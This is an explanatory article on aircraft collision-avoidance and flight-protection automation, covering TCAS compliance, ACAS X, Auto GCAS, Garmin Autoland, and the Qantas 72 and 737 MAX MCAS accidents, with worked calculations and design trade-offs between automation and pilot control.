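Measured by Method B, airline crews followed 59% of orders, compared with 40% for business jet crews. TCAS strengthens or reverses its first order when the first manoeuvre is not working. More than half of the responses to these changed orders were too weak or in the wrong direction, though this figure is based on only about 30 cases.

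Ignoring an order appeared to reduce separation. Among aircraft that passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, two crews who followed a climb order cleared the other aircraft by an average of 625 feet vertically. The 17 who did not respond averaged 297 feet, and one passed with 24 feet of vertical separation. These samples are very small, and the aircraft may have been up to one nautical mile apart horizontally.

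Some aircraft could not have received an order because their TCAS was out of service. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, reports an average of 122 such flights a day, or 1.4% of the airline flights in the two weeks the researchers checked.

### Are the pilots who ignore TCAS right?

Pilots may have good reasons for not complying, but the European study did not investigate them. Londner and Moss analysed United States radar data on 80,955 encounters near large airports between 2008 and 2016 that began with an order to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Even by this lenient standard, only 56% responded.

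The response rate was 29% when the order reversed the aircraft's existing climb or descent. The rate fell to 7% if the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways. Pilots in that situation can often see the aircraft on the other runway and know it is supposed to be there, and obeying would usually mean abandoning the landing.

Many orders are nuisance activations, given when a competent person would see no need for them. Londner and Moss cite an analysis that found 51% of US advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. TCAS doesn't receive controllers' clearances, so if a jet is climbing quickly towards another, the software may issue an order even though the climbing jet's pilots intend to level off 1,000 feet below.

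That defence depends on pilots ignoring only harmless orders. Londner and Moss tested this by applying the observed response rates to nearly four million simulated encounters, most far more dangerous than those in the radar data. They found that pilots were less likely to respond in the types of encounter where responding helped more on average. Simulations that give every pilot the same average response rate therefore underestimate the risk of collision.

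The response rates come from mostly safe encounters, which weakens this argument. A pilot who ignores a familiar warning beside a parallel runway might still react to a real threat. But not all non-compliance happens because pilots can see the other aircraft. Crews above 29,000 feet are less likely to see it in time, yet in the European data they followed climb orders no more often than crews at low altitude.

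### Letting the autopilot carry out the order

On a conventional airliner, a pilot who gets an advisory disconnects the autopilot, reads the required vertical speed from an instrument and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus has linked TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when the advisory comes, it flies the required climb or descent while the pilots monitor it, and they can disconnect it at any time. If the autopilot is off, guidance bars on the pilot's display show how to steer. Airbus first certified the system on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models.

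When the autopilot flies the advisory, the pilot moves from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", supervising the manoeuvre instead of flying it. The manoeuvre happens unless the pilot intervenes, whereas on a conventional aircraft it happens only if the pilot flies it.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European research programme, used simulations to estimate the effect of having all aircraft with TCAS respond to its advisories automatically. It measured the risk ratio, which is the chance of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. For manual flying, the risk ratio was 32.3%, assuming that 20% of pilots ignore their advisories and the rest respond perfectly.

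The table shows the results for autopilots that accelerate at 0.25 g. In the middle column, as many pilots as before prevent the manoeuvre.

| Autopilot starts after | Risk ratio if 20% still don't comply | Risk ratio if every order is flown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 s | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 s | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 s | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The SESAR Joint Undertaking recommends that the autopilot respond to a collision-avoidance order within 4 seconds, because automation then reduces the risk whether or not more pilots comply. If the autopilot takes 5 seconds and compliance stays the same, the risk is slightly higher than with manual flying. This is because the simulated autopilot took as long to respond to a changed order as to the first one, while the ideal pilot responds to changed orders more quickly.

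Speed is the smaller part of the benefit, however. An autopilot that starts after 4 seconds lowers the risk ratio by only 1.4 percentage points if compliance stays the same, but by almost 20 points if every order is flown. Even a sluggish 7-second autopilot beats manual flying if nobody switches it off. The case for automation therefore depends on whether pilots leave it on, which a simulation cannot show. (Airbus, which had already developed such a system, was one of the four organisations that approved the report.)

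A faster response can also let TCAS wait longer before issuing an order. In another simulation, TCAS issued its orders 3 seconds later than usual and the autopilot started to respond 2 seconds after that. The risk still fell by about 60%, and some unnecessary orders disappeared because the climbing aircraft had started to level off before TCAS had to issue one. But the delay made one encounter more dangerous. TCAS ordered a climb instead of a descent, and the other aircraft started to climb just afterwards. The two passed 50 feet apart vertically, compared with 1,200 feet under the normal timing.

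### ACAS X: calculating the decisions beforehand

Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS II by hand. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its successor, ACAS X, for the FAA by describing the problem mathematically and having a computer work out the best decision for every situation.

The description has three main parts, which are states, actions and penalties. A state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and any order already in force. An action is an order, such as climb or descend, or no order at all. Penalties reflect how bad the outcomes are, so they are very high for a near collision and much lower for disturbing the pilots or reversing an order. The model also needs the probability that each action leads from one state to another, because neither the other aircraft nor the pilot is fully predictable.

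The computer finds the best actions by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. Let V(t, s) be the lowest expected cost from state s with t steps left. Then:

V(t, s) = minimum over all actions a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(t − 1, s′) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and Σ sums over all possible next states. At t = 0, V is the collision penalty if the aircraft are too close and zero otherwise.

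In a small example, two aircraft are either on a collision course or clear of each other. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 60 for ordering a climb. If the system waits, a collision course has a 50% chance of resolving itself in each step, for instance because the other aircraft levels off. Ordering a climb raises the chance of resolving it to 90%. Aircraft that are clear have a 2% chance per step of getting onto a collision course, whatever the system does.

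| Steps left | State | Cost of waiting | Cost of ordering a climb | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision course | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 60 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 160 | Climb |
| 1 | Clear | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 60 + 20 = 80 | Wait |
| 2 | Collision course | 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 20 = 90 | 60 + 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 20 = 94 | Wait |
| 2 | Clear | 0.02 × 160 + 0.98 × 20 = 22.8 | 60 + 22.8 = 82.8 | Wait |

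With two steps left, it is slightly better to wait even on a collision course, because the danger may pass and there is still time for an order. With one step left, the system has to act. If the penalty for an order is 20 instead of 60, the total penalty at two steps is 50 for climbing and 70 for waiting, so the system acts earlier. The engineers who set these penalties therefore decide, before any flight, how many unnecessary orders to accept for a lower risk of collision.

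The real calculation covers millions of states and produces a table of the expected cost of each action in each state. In flight, the computer only has to look up these costs. Because its sensors are not exact, it weights several possible states by their probability and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

ACAS X has features of both fixed rules and learned components. Nobody wrote the individual decisions, and the probabilities behind them can come from radar recordings. But the decision table does not change in flight, and engineers can check any entry against the model. For ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, researchers have also compressed the table into neural networks, which are learned components.

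This approach is useful because the model can account for pilots who don't always obey. Londner and Moss give the example of an encounter in which descending would be safer if every pilot obeyed, but pilots are more likely to follow an order to climb. A system that assumed that every pilot obeys would order a descent, even though ordering a climb would prevent more collisions.

Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the specification for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. In 2026 nearly all airliners still carry TCAS II, and ACAS Xa has to coordinate with it. Replacement is likely to be slow. Version 7 of TCAS II became available around 2000, yet about 37% of the US recordings that Londner and Moss used, which began in 2008, were in the previous version's data format.

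## Systems that take the controls to avoid the ground or to land

On most airliners, TCAS issues an order and the pilot carries it out. Two other systems fly the aircraft themselves. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter out of a dive in the last second in which recovery is still possible, so nobody has time to review its decision. Garmin Emergency Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it. This can take twenty minutes, which leaves plenty of time for review, but the system's designers assumed that the pilot would be unconscious.

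### Why warnings did not keep fighters off the ground

Controlled flight into terrain means flying a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated on a target for too long. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Before Auto GCAS, the US Air Force put six different warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong manoeuvre. Other pilots heard so many unnecessary warnings that they ignored them or switched them off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*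 (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) had already described these nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology.

Better-timed warnings would probably not have helped. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, and TCAS allows five seconds for that. Fighter pilots are content to get much less than five seconds from the point where they must pull up, so a warning that early would sound during many normal attacks. A warning late enough not to annoy them would leave too little time to react.

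The Air Force had a working automatic system in the early 1990s, but halted the programme because of a study of disorientation accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel and physician, noticed that the study counted accidents without accounting for flying hours. He told Airman Magazine that when he added the hours, he found that pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated caused most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft, not combat or mechanical failure.

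### How the jet recovers

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the jet on the map, and the software reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of its highest points. *F-16 Reference* describes a simulation of the jet's motion that runs throughout the flight and accounts for the fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's own delay. The software uses this simulation to continually calculate the path the jet would follow if a recovery started at that moment.

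The software does nothing as long as that path clears the terrain profile. As the margin shrinks, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other, and a warning sounds. If the recovery path is about to touch the profile, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. It follows fixed rules and has no learned component. It is an example of run-time assurance, except that the monitor overrides the pilot rather than a complex controller.

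Burns's team chose the trigger after pilots flew test aircraft towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to go closer than about 1.5 seconds, so the team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up by then, and one who isn't no longer has time to notice the danger, understand it and respond.

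### A worked example

If a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 300 metres per second, and takes one second to roll its wings level, it loses 212 metres of height during the roll.

In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift. One of those five only offsets gravity, so 4 g is left to bend the flight path upwards. At constant speed, the path is part of a circle:

radius = speed² / (4 × 9.81) = 300² / 39.24 ≈ 2,294 m

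height lost in the pull-up = radius × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 672 m

The whole recovery needs 212 + 672, or about 880 metres. If the system acts with 0.5 seconds to spare, it starts the recovery 106 metres higher, at about 990 metres above the ground.

At that height, the jet is still 4.7 seconds from hitting the ground. Burns described the pilots' limit as 1.5 seconds from impact, but must have meant 1.5 seconds before it was too late to begin a recovery, because a jet 1.5 seconds from impact would be at 320 metres, too low to recover. By that measure, a test pilot would have pulled up at about 1,200 metres, one second before the system does.

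The same calculation shows why a fixed trigger altitude works badly:

| Dive angle | Height the recovery needs | Height at which the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 87 m | 113 m |
| 30° | 457 m | 532 m |
| 45° | 884 m | 990 m |
| 60° | 1,407 m | 1,537 m |

A system that always acted at 990 metres would interrupt every low pass and still lose a jet in a 60-degree dive. (The F-22 does use a preset altitude, according to Air Force Magazine, because its programme office adopted the recovery manoeuvre without the terrain scan.)

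The example ignores that a real jet's speed changes during the dive and pull-up, that the g-force takes time to build, and that the ground is seldom flat. It also assumes that gravity works fully against the pull-up throughout, which is true only once the jet is level. Correcting for that alone would reduce the height needed by about 25 metres. The example makes no allowance for errors in the map or the jet's position. In the 10-degree dive, the half-second margin equals only 26 metres of height, so a map that put a ridge 30 metres too low would be enough to cause a crash.

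### Why avoiding nuisance comes before saving the jet

The developers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) explicitly defend this order in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, although it seems backwards for a safety system.

The main argument for having the system act late is that pilots can switch it off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes but pulls up unnecessarily so often that pilots turn it off on a fifth of their flights. It then prevents about 78% overall. A version that acts later and prevents 90% would save more people if every pilot left it on. An unnecessary 5 g pull-up can also be dangerous, for example when another jet is flying close above.

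To measure what pilots consider a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and start a recovery when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used these tests to establish what Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call a nuisance budget, the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it would clear the ground. Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but time turned out to be the better measure because the acceptable time is the same for all aircraft once the software accounts for how hard each can manoeuvre.

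LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the FAA on light aircraft, separate two kinds of unwanted activation. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but acts too early. An erroneous activation has no obvious reason, or comes from a fault such as a mistake in the terrain database, and it can steer a safe aircraft towards a collision. They propose these limits:

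| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Failure to avoid the ground | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| The same en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

The system must therefore create a danger 10 to 100 times less often than it fails to remove one. A pilot it fails to save is no worse off than without the system, but a mistaken activation can kill someone who was safe.

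### What the pilot can still do

The pilot can disable Auto GCAS beforehand and override it during the recovery. In the example, the pull-up lasts about six seconds, long enough for an alert pilot to notice a mistaken pull-up and stop it. The pilot can also pull back on the stick to make the recovery harder than 5 g. At 7 g, the same dive would need about 220 metres less height.

The first pilot the system saved did that and pulled 7 g. Air Force Magazine reports that he recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, roughly 1,300 feet higher than the software would have managed alone. But it also quotes Burns as saying that the pilot recovered just over 500 feet up.

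Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about why they trusted Auto GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons that let them anticipate a recovery, and a manoeuvre that matched their training. Unlike a typical squadron pilot, they had seen the system work many times. Mark Skoog, who co-wrote the study, had also helped to develop Auto GCAS, so the study is not an independent assessment.

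Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how low they can go, or fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots take more risks instead, they will depend on the system more often, including in the rare cases it cannot handle.

### Saves and losses

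In the test programme that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. Even a perfect run of that length is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560, and test pilots set up these dives deliberately. Experience in service began four years later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | The Air Force starts installing the system on newer F-16s |
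| 6 November 2014 | A contract pilot becomes disoriented and crashes into the Gulf of Mexico |
| November 2014 | First save, during a steep strafing attack |
| 1 December 2014 | A captain loses his bearings on approach to a base in the Middle East and dies |
| Within two months of the first save | Second save, on a training flight over the Mediterranean |
| May 2016 | Fourth save, the unconscious student from Arizona |

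The second pilot knew both men who died. In a letter to the developers, he wrote that introducing the system earlier might have prevented both crashes.

Sources differ slightly on how many aircraft and pilots the system has saved. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither dates its count, so one may be older. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a company executive's total of "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft". Both pilot totals exceed the ten lives that the Air Force in 2016 expected to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet.

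A count of saves leaves out the flying hours and any crashes that the system failed to prevent, which is the same gap that Mapes found in the old study. The Air Force Research Laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but this appears to be a design figure. Lyons and colleagues describe it as the share of historical accidents that the system was designed to prevent.

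The F-35 received the system in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also add it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans for such a system on civil aircraft in the near future.

Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. In the diving example, a 2 g pull-up would need about 2,900 metres instead of 880. A civil system therefore has to act earlier, but this bothers civilian pilots less because they rarely fly close to the ground on purpose. LeClair and colleagues consider 4 to 10 seconds acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot. They flew an experimental version in a light aircraft for 61 hours, and it avoided the ground in re-enactments of real accidents. The flights also revealed critical flaws in the software.

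### Garmin Autoland

In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew for nearly four hours without anyone on board answering the radio, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Investigators concluded that the cabin had lost pressure and the pilots had passed out. There were hours in which to save the aircraft, but nobody able to act could reach the controls. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the accident led Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, to develop Autoland.

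A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, or after another Garmin function has been bringing the aircraft down for some time because of low cabin pressure. The autopilot and automatic throttle first hold the aircraft level, or make it climb if high ground is nearby, while the software looks for an airport.

According to AVweb's *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, the Autoland software compares runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel. A synthetic voice then tells air traffic control where the aircraft is going, and passengers can talk to controllers through a touchscreen. Garmin put these controls on the screen partly to keep frightened passengers from touching the button that disconnects the autopilot.

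Finally, the system flies the approach, touches down, steers along the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Correcting for crosswinds was especially hard to program because pilots do it largely by feel. Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and made the first fully automatic landing in 2016. The Air Current describes Autoland as deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same inputs in the same way.

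The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried it (AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency.

### The landing in Colorado

That emergency happened on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The low cabin pressure triggered the automatic descent and then Autoland, which chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Garmin confirmed that the landing was successful (Thurber, 2025, *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*).

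Over the radio, the synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Both pilots were conscious and could have cancelled Autoland at any point. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, later said they left it on because the aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and they had to use either all of the system or none of it. They watched it and were ready to take over (King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*).

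Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company had designed Autoland to work if the crew could do nothing. On this flight, two pilots were supervising the system, but it left them few options. One of them said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. To change frequency, they would have had to cancel the automatic landing.

That principle is sensible when the pilot really is unconscious. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aircraft certification, argues that automating a whole task is generally safer than sharing it, because sharing creates more chances for misunderstanding between people and machines. If the pilots are conscious, such misunderstandings are possible again.

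### A lower standard of reliability

Airliners routinely use automatic landing systems, which can land in very poor visibility. These systems need two or three copies of the autopilot, radar altimeter and navigation equipment, plus suitable equipment at the airport. Garmin believed that fully meeting these requirements, including a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, would make its Autoland system too expensive for small aircraft. It argued that if the pilot could not fly, the aircraft would probably crash without Autoland, so even a less reliable system would save lives. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed.

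This argument no longer holds when a healthy pilot is at the controls. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashes on one landing in 1,000. It would still remove almost all of the danger for an unconscious pilot flying alone. But if two healthy pilots would crash in only one such emergency in 10,000, leaving Autoland on makes a crash ten times as likely. Pilots cannot make this comparison with real figures, because Straub would not say which requirements Garmin had relaxed.

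The King Air crew may still have chosen well. Ice, cloud and mountains raise the risk of flying by hand, and pilots cannot be sure of their own judgment after a sudden loss of pressure. But their safe landing is very weak evidence of how reliable Autoland is, because even a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of landing safely that day.

Autoland also cannot go around, that is, break off a landing and climb away for another attempt. If a vehicle had been on the runway, the pilots would have had to notice it, cancel Autoland and climb by hand, perhaps with only seconds left. They had 19 minutes to supervise the flight, but the decision most likely to need a person would have come when they had the least time to make it. The Air Current found that the Autoland supplement to the aircraft's flight manual does not mention that the system cannot go around, and could not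 establish whether any operator had formal training for pilots who monitor it.

The supplement restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partial incapacitation is enough. Buffalo River Aviation relied instead on the captain's authority to depart from any rule in an emergency. King Air Magazine describes Autoland as a tool for other emergencies too, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA-approved wording.

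The FAA said it was investigating the flight (AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*). Despite that headline, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, said only that it was collecting information to decide whether to open an investigation, according to a news text reposted in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*. Neither agency appears to have published findings since. The FAA has said it may update training and procedures, and Garmin is reconsidering some assumptions about who will be awake when Autoland is flying the aircraft.

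## Limiting the damage when an automatic flight system is wrong

Auto GCAS and Autoland are meant for pilots who cannot fly the aircraft. Airliners also have software that moves the controls while healthy pilots are flying, often to prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) becomes too large. Lowering the nose corrects this by reducing the angle.

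Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a vane or its electronics give a false reading, the flight control software may push the nose down on an aircraft that is flying normally. This happened to an Airbus in 2008, a Boeing in 2018 and another Boeing in 2019. The software in all three followed fixed rules and had no learned component.

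### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian investigation, one of the aircraft's three air data units began to mix false values with correct ones. The unit often labelled the value of one quantity as another, and the investigators could not determine why.

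| Seconds after the first false data | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 121 | The nose suddenly pitches down, reaching 8.4° below level |
| 123 | The aircraft starts to respond to the captain's stick |
| 282 | The nose pitches down again, to 3.5° |
| About 3,100 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and dropped 150 feet. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

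The A330's three primary flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times per second. If one reading differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, they ignored the unit supplying it for the rest of the flight. To bridge shorter errors, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted one fresh sample without comparing it with the other sensors' readings. If one spike started the 1.2-second period and a second was present when it ended, the second could therefore pass unchecked.

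The true angle was 2.3° and the false reading was 50.6°. The computers averaged the readings from sensors 1 and 2, giving about 26°. Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators a total of 10° nose-down, 4° from one and 6° from the other.

If the computers had used the middle reading instead of the average, the spike would have had no effect. Airbus avoided the middle reading because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle reading wrong even if the sensor on the left is correct.

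Each computer also had two channels that did the same calculation and compared results. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so they disagreed during the first pitch-down, and control of the elevators passed to another computer. That computer applied the same rule to the same false data and caused the second pitch-down. Separate teams had programmed the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same flaw.

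The crew had two minutes before the first pitch-down, which was enough time to prevent it by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit. But they received no message instructing them to do so, and they had no reason to connect the confusing warnings with the flight controls. Eight days later Airbus issued a procedure for this failure. When the failure recurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds.

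Airbus later removed the 1.2-second period and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings keep jumping. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate met the certification rules, which allow a failure that seriously injures a few people at most about once in 10 million flight hours.

### Boeing's MCAS

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. When a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle gets too high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

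On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX received a replacement left sensor that read about 21° too high. Indonesia's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) describes how the next crew struggled with repeated nose-down movements until they switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and completed the flight by turning the trim wheel by hand. The captain's written report did not mention the stall warning or that the crew had switched off the motor.

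A different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning with the faulty sensor still installed. In the table, lower trim values mean more nose-down trim.

| Seconds before the recording ends | Event |
|---|---|
| 561 | The flaps are up, and automatic trim lowers the nose for about 10 seconds |
| 550 | The crew start to trim the nose back up and put the flaps out again |
| 387 | With the flaps up again, MCAS resumes |
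| 66 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 54 | MCAS acts for 8 seconds, and trim falls from 5.4 to 3.4 units |
| 27 | MCAS acts for 8 seconds, and trim falls to 1.3 |
| 11 | MCAS acts for 4 seconds, and trim falls to 0.3 |
| 8 | The aircraft is descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute |

All 189 people on board died. After MCAS resumed, it acted 26 times in six and a half minutes. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it reactivated five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully cancel the nose-down trim with the switches each time. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was acting, because MCAS is supposed to push the nose down even when the pilot is pulling back.

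AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes another assumption, taken from FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. KNKT's timeline shows that the first nose-down movement ran for 11 seconds before anyone trimmed against it. Once MCAS resumed, the captain countered each activation after about four seconds on average and kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes. After the first officer took over, MCAS trimmed nose-down for more than 20 seconds, and he trimmed nose-up for only about 10.

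The three-second estimate was therefore too short for the crew to react to the first failure, but the larger problem was probably that it was based on one failure and one response. The failure returned every 15 seconds while the crew were searching through a checklist. KNKT also found that a warning about disagreeing angle sensors, which should have been on every 737 MAX, did not work on aircraft without an optional angle display. With that warning, mechanics would probably have found the faulty sensor the night before.

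On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board (Key.Aero). An angle-of-attack vane had broken off. According to the Ethiopian preliminary report, the crew switched off the electric trim about 35 seconds after the first MCAS command, as Boeing's new instructions required. But at high speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on after about three minutes, and MCAS acted again about 25 seconds before the recording ends.

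Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed to the crash. The final Ethiopian report gives MCAS as the probable cause (AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB argues that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures (Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*). BEA (2023), the French investigation agency, agrees about the role of MCAS but wants more analysis of what the crew did before the system activated.

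A safeguard that depends on pilots diagnosing an unfamiliar failure should not count as reliable. Two of the three crews who faced the Boeing 737 MAX fault died. The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible, since the first Lion Air crew recovered, but that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months (Flightradar24). Under the FAA's 2020 directive, MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column.

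### Four ways to contain a wrong decision

Designers can compare sensors, reject implausible readings, limit what the system may do, and provide a safe fallback for when it fails. The two aircraft had very different combinations of these protections:

| | A330 in 2008 | 737 MAX in 2018 | 737 MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors compared | Three, with a brief gap | None | Two |
| Size of one action | 10° of elevator for about 2 seconds | Up to about 10 seconds of stabiliser movement | No more than the column can counter |
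| Repetition | Possible, but each event disabled computers | Unlimited | Once per high-angle event |
| Fallback | A simpler control mode | Pilots had to switch off the motor | MCAS stops by itself |

Software that compares two sensors can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to shut off the function that relies on them. A third sensor lets it reject the faulty reading and keep the function running. Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If failures are independent, two of the three fail in the same hour about three times in 10 billion hours. But if just one failure in a hundred affects two sensors at once, for instance because of ice, two sensors fail together a thousand times as often.

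Airbus had judged it extremely improbable that two sensors on the A330 would be wrong together. In November 2014, two of the three sensor vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third, correct vane and pushed the nose down. The crew stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet, and later switched off air data units to disable the protection that had pushed the nose down.

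Plausibility checks could have caught both faults. The A330's angle of attack cannot jump by 48° between two samples taken 40 milliseconds apart. The air data unit checked whether values were within a permitted range, but only before the step where the error arose, and most of the spikes were within that range. On the Lion Air jet, the two sensors already differed by 21° during the take-off roll, more than two minutes before the first automatic nose-down movement.

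Limits on the automatic systems' authority explain much of the difference in deaths between the A330 and Lion Air accidents. On the A330, one of the two protective functions worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Below 500 feet, the other waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected a data spike that long. The ATSB therefore considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse accident. MCAS had no comparable restriction near the ground, and the automatic trim first lowered the Lion Air jet's nose less than two minutes into the flight.

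Switching to a fallback mode brings its own risk, because the aircraft responds differently to the controls while the pilots are already dealing with a failure. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the controls reverted to a mode without full stall protection. A pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

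### Should pilots be able to exceed the limits?

In normal operation, Airbus's flight control software does not let pilots exceed certain limits. On the A330, these are about 2.5 g, 67° of bank and a maximum angle of attack set to prevent a stall. Flight envelope protection on Boeing's 777 and 787 instead makes the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, and a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

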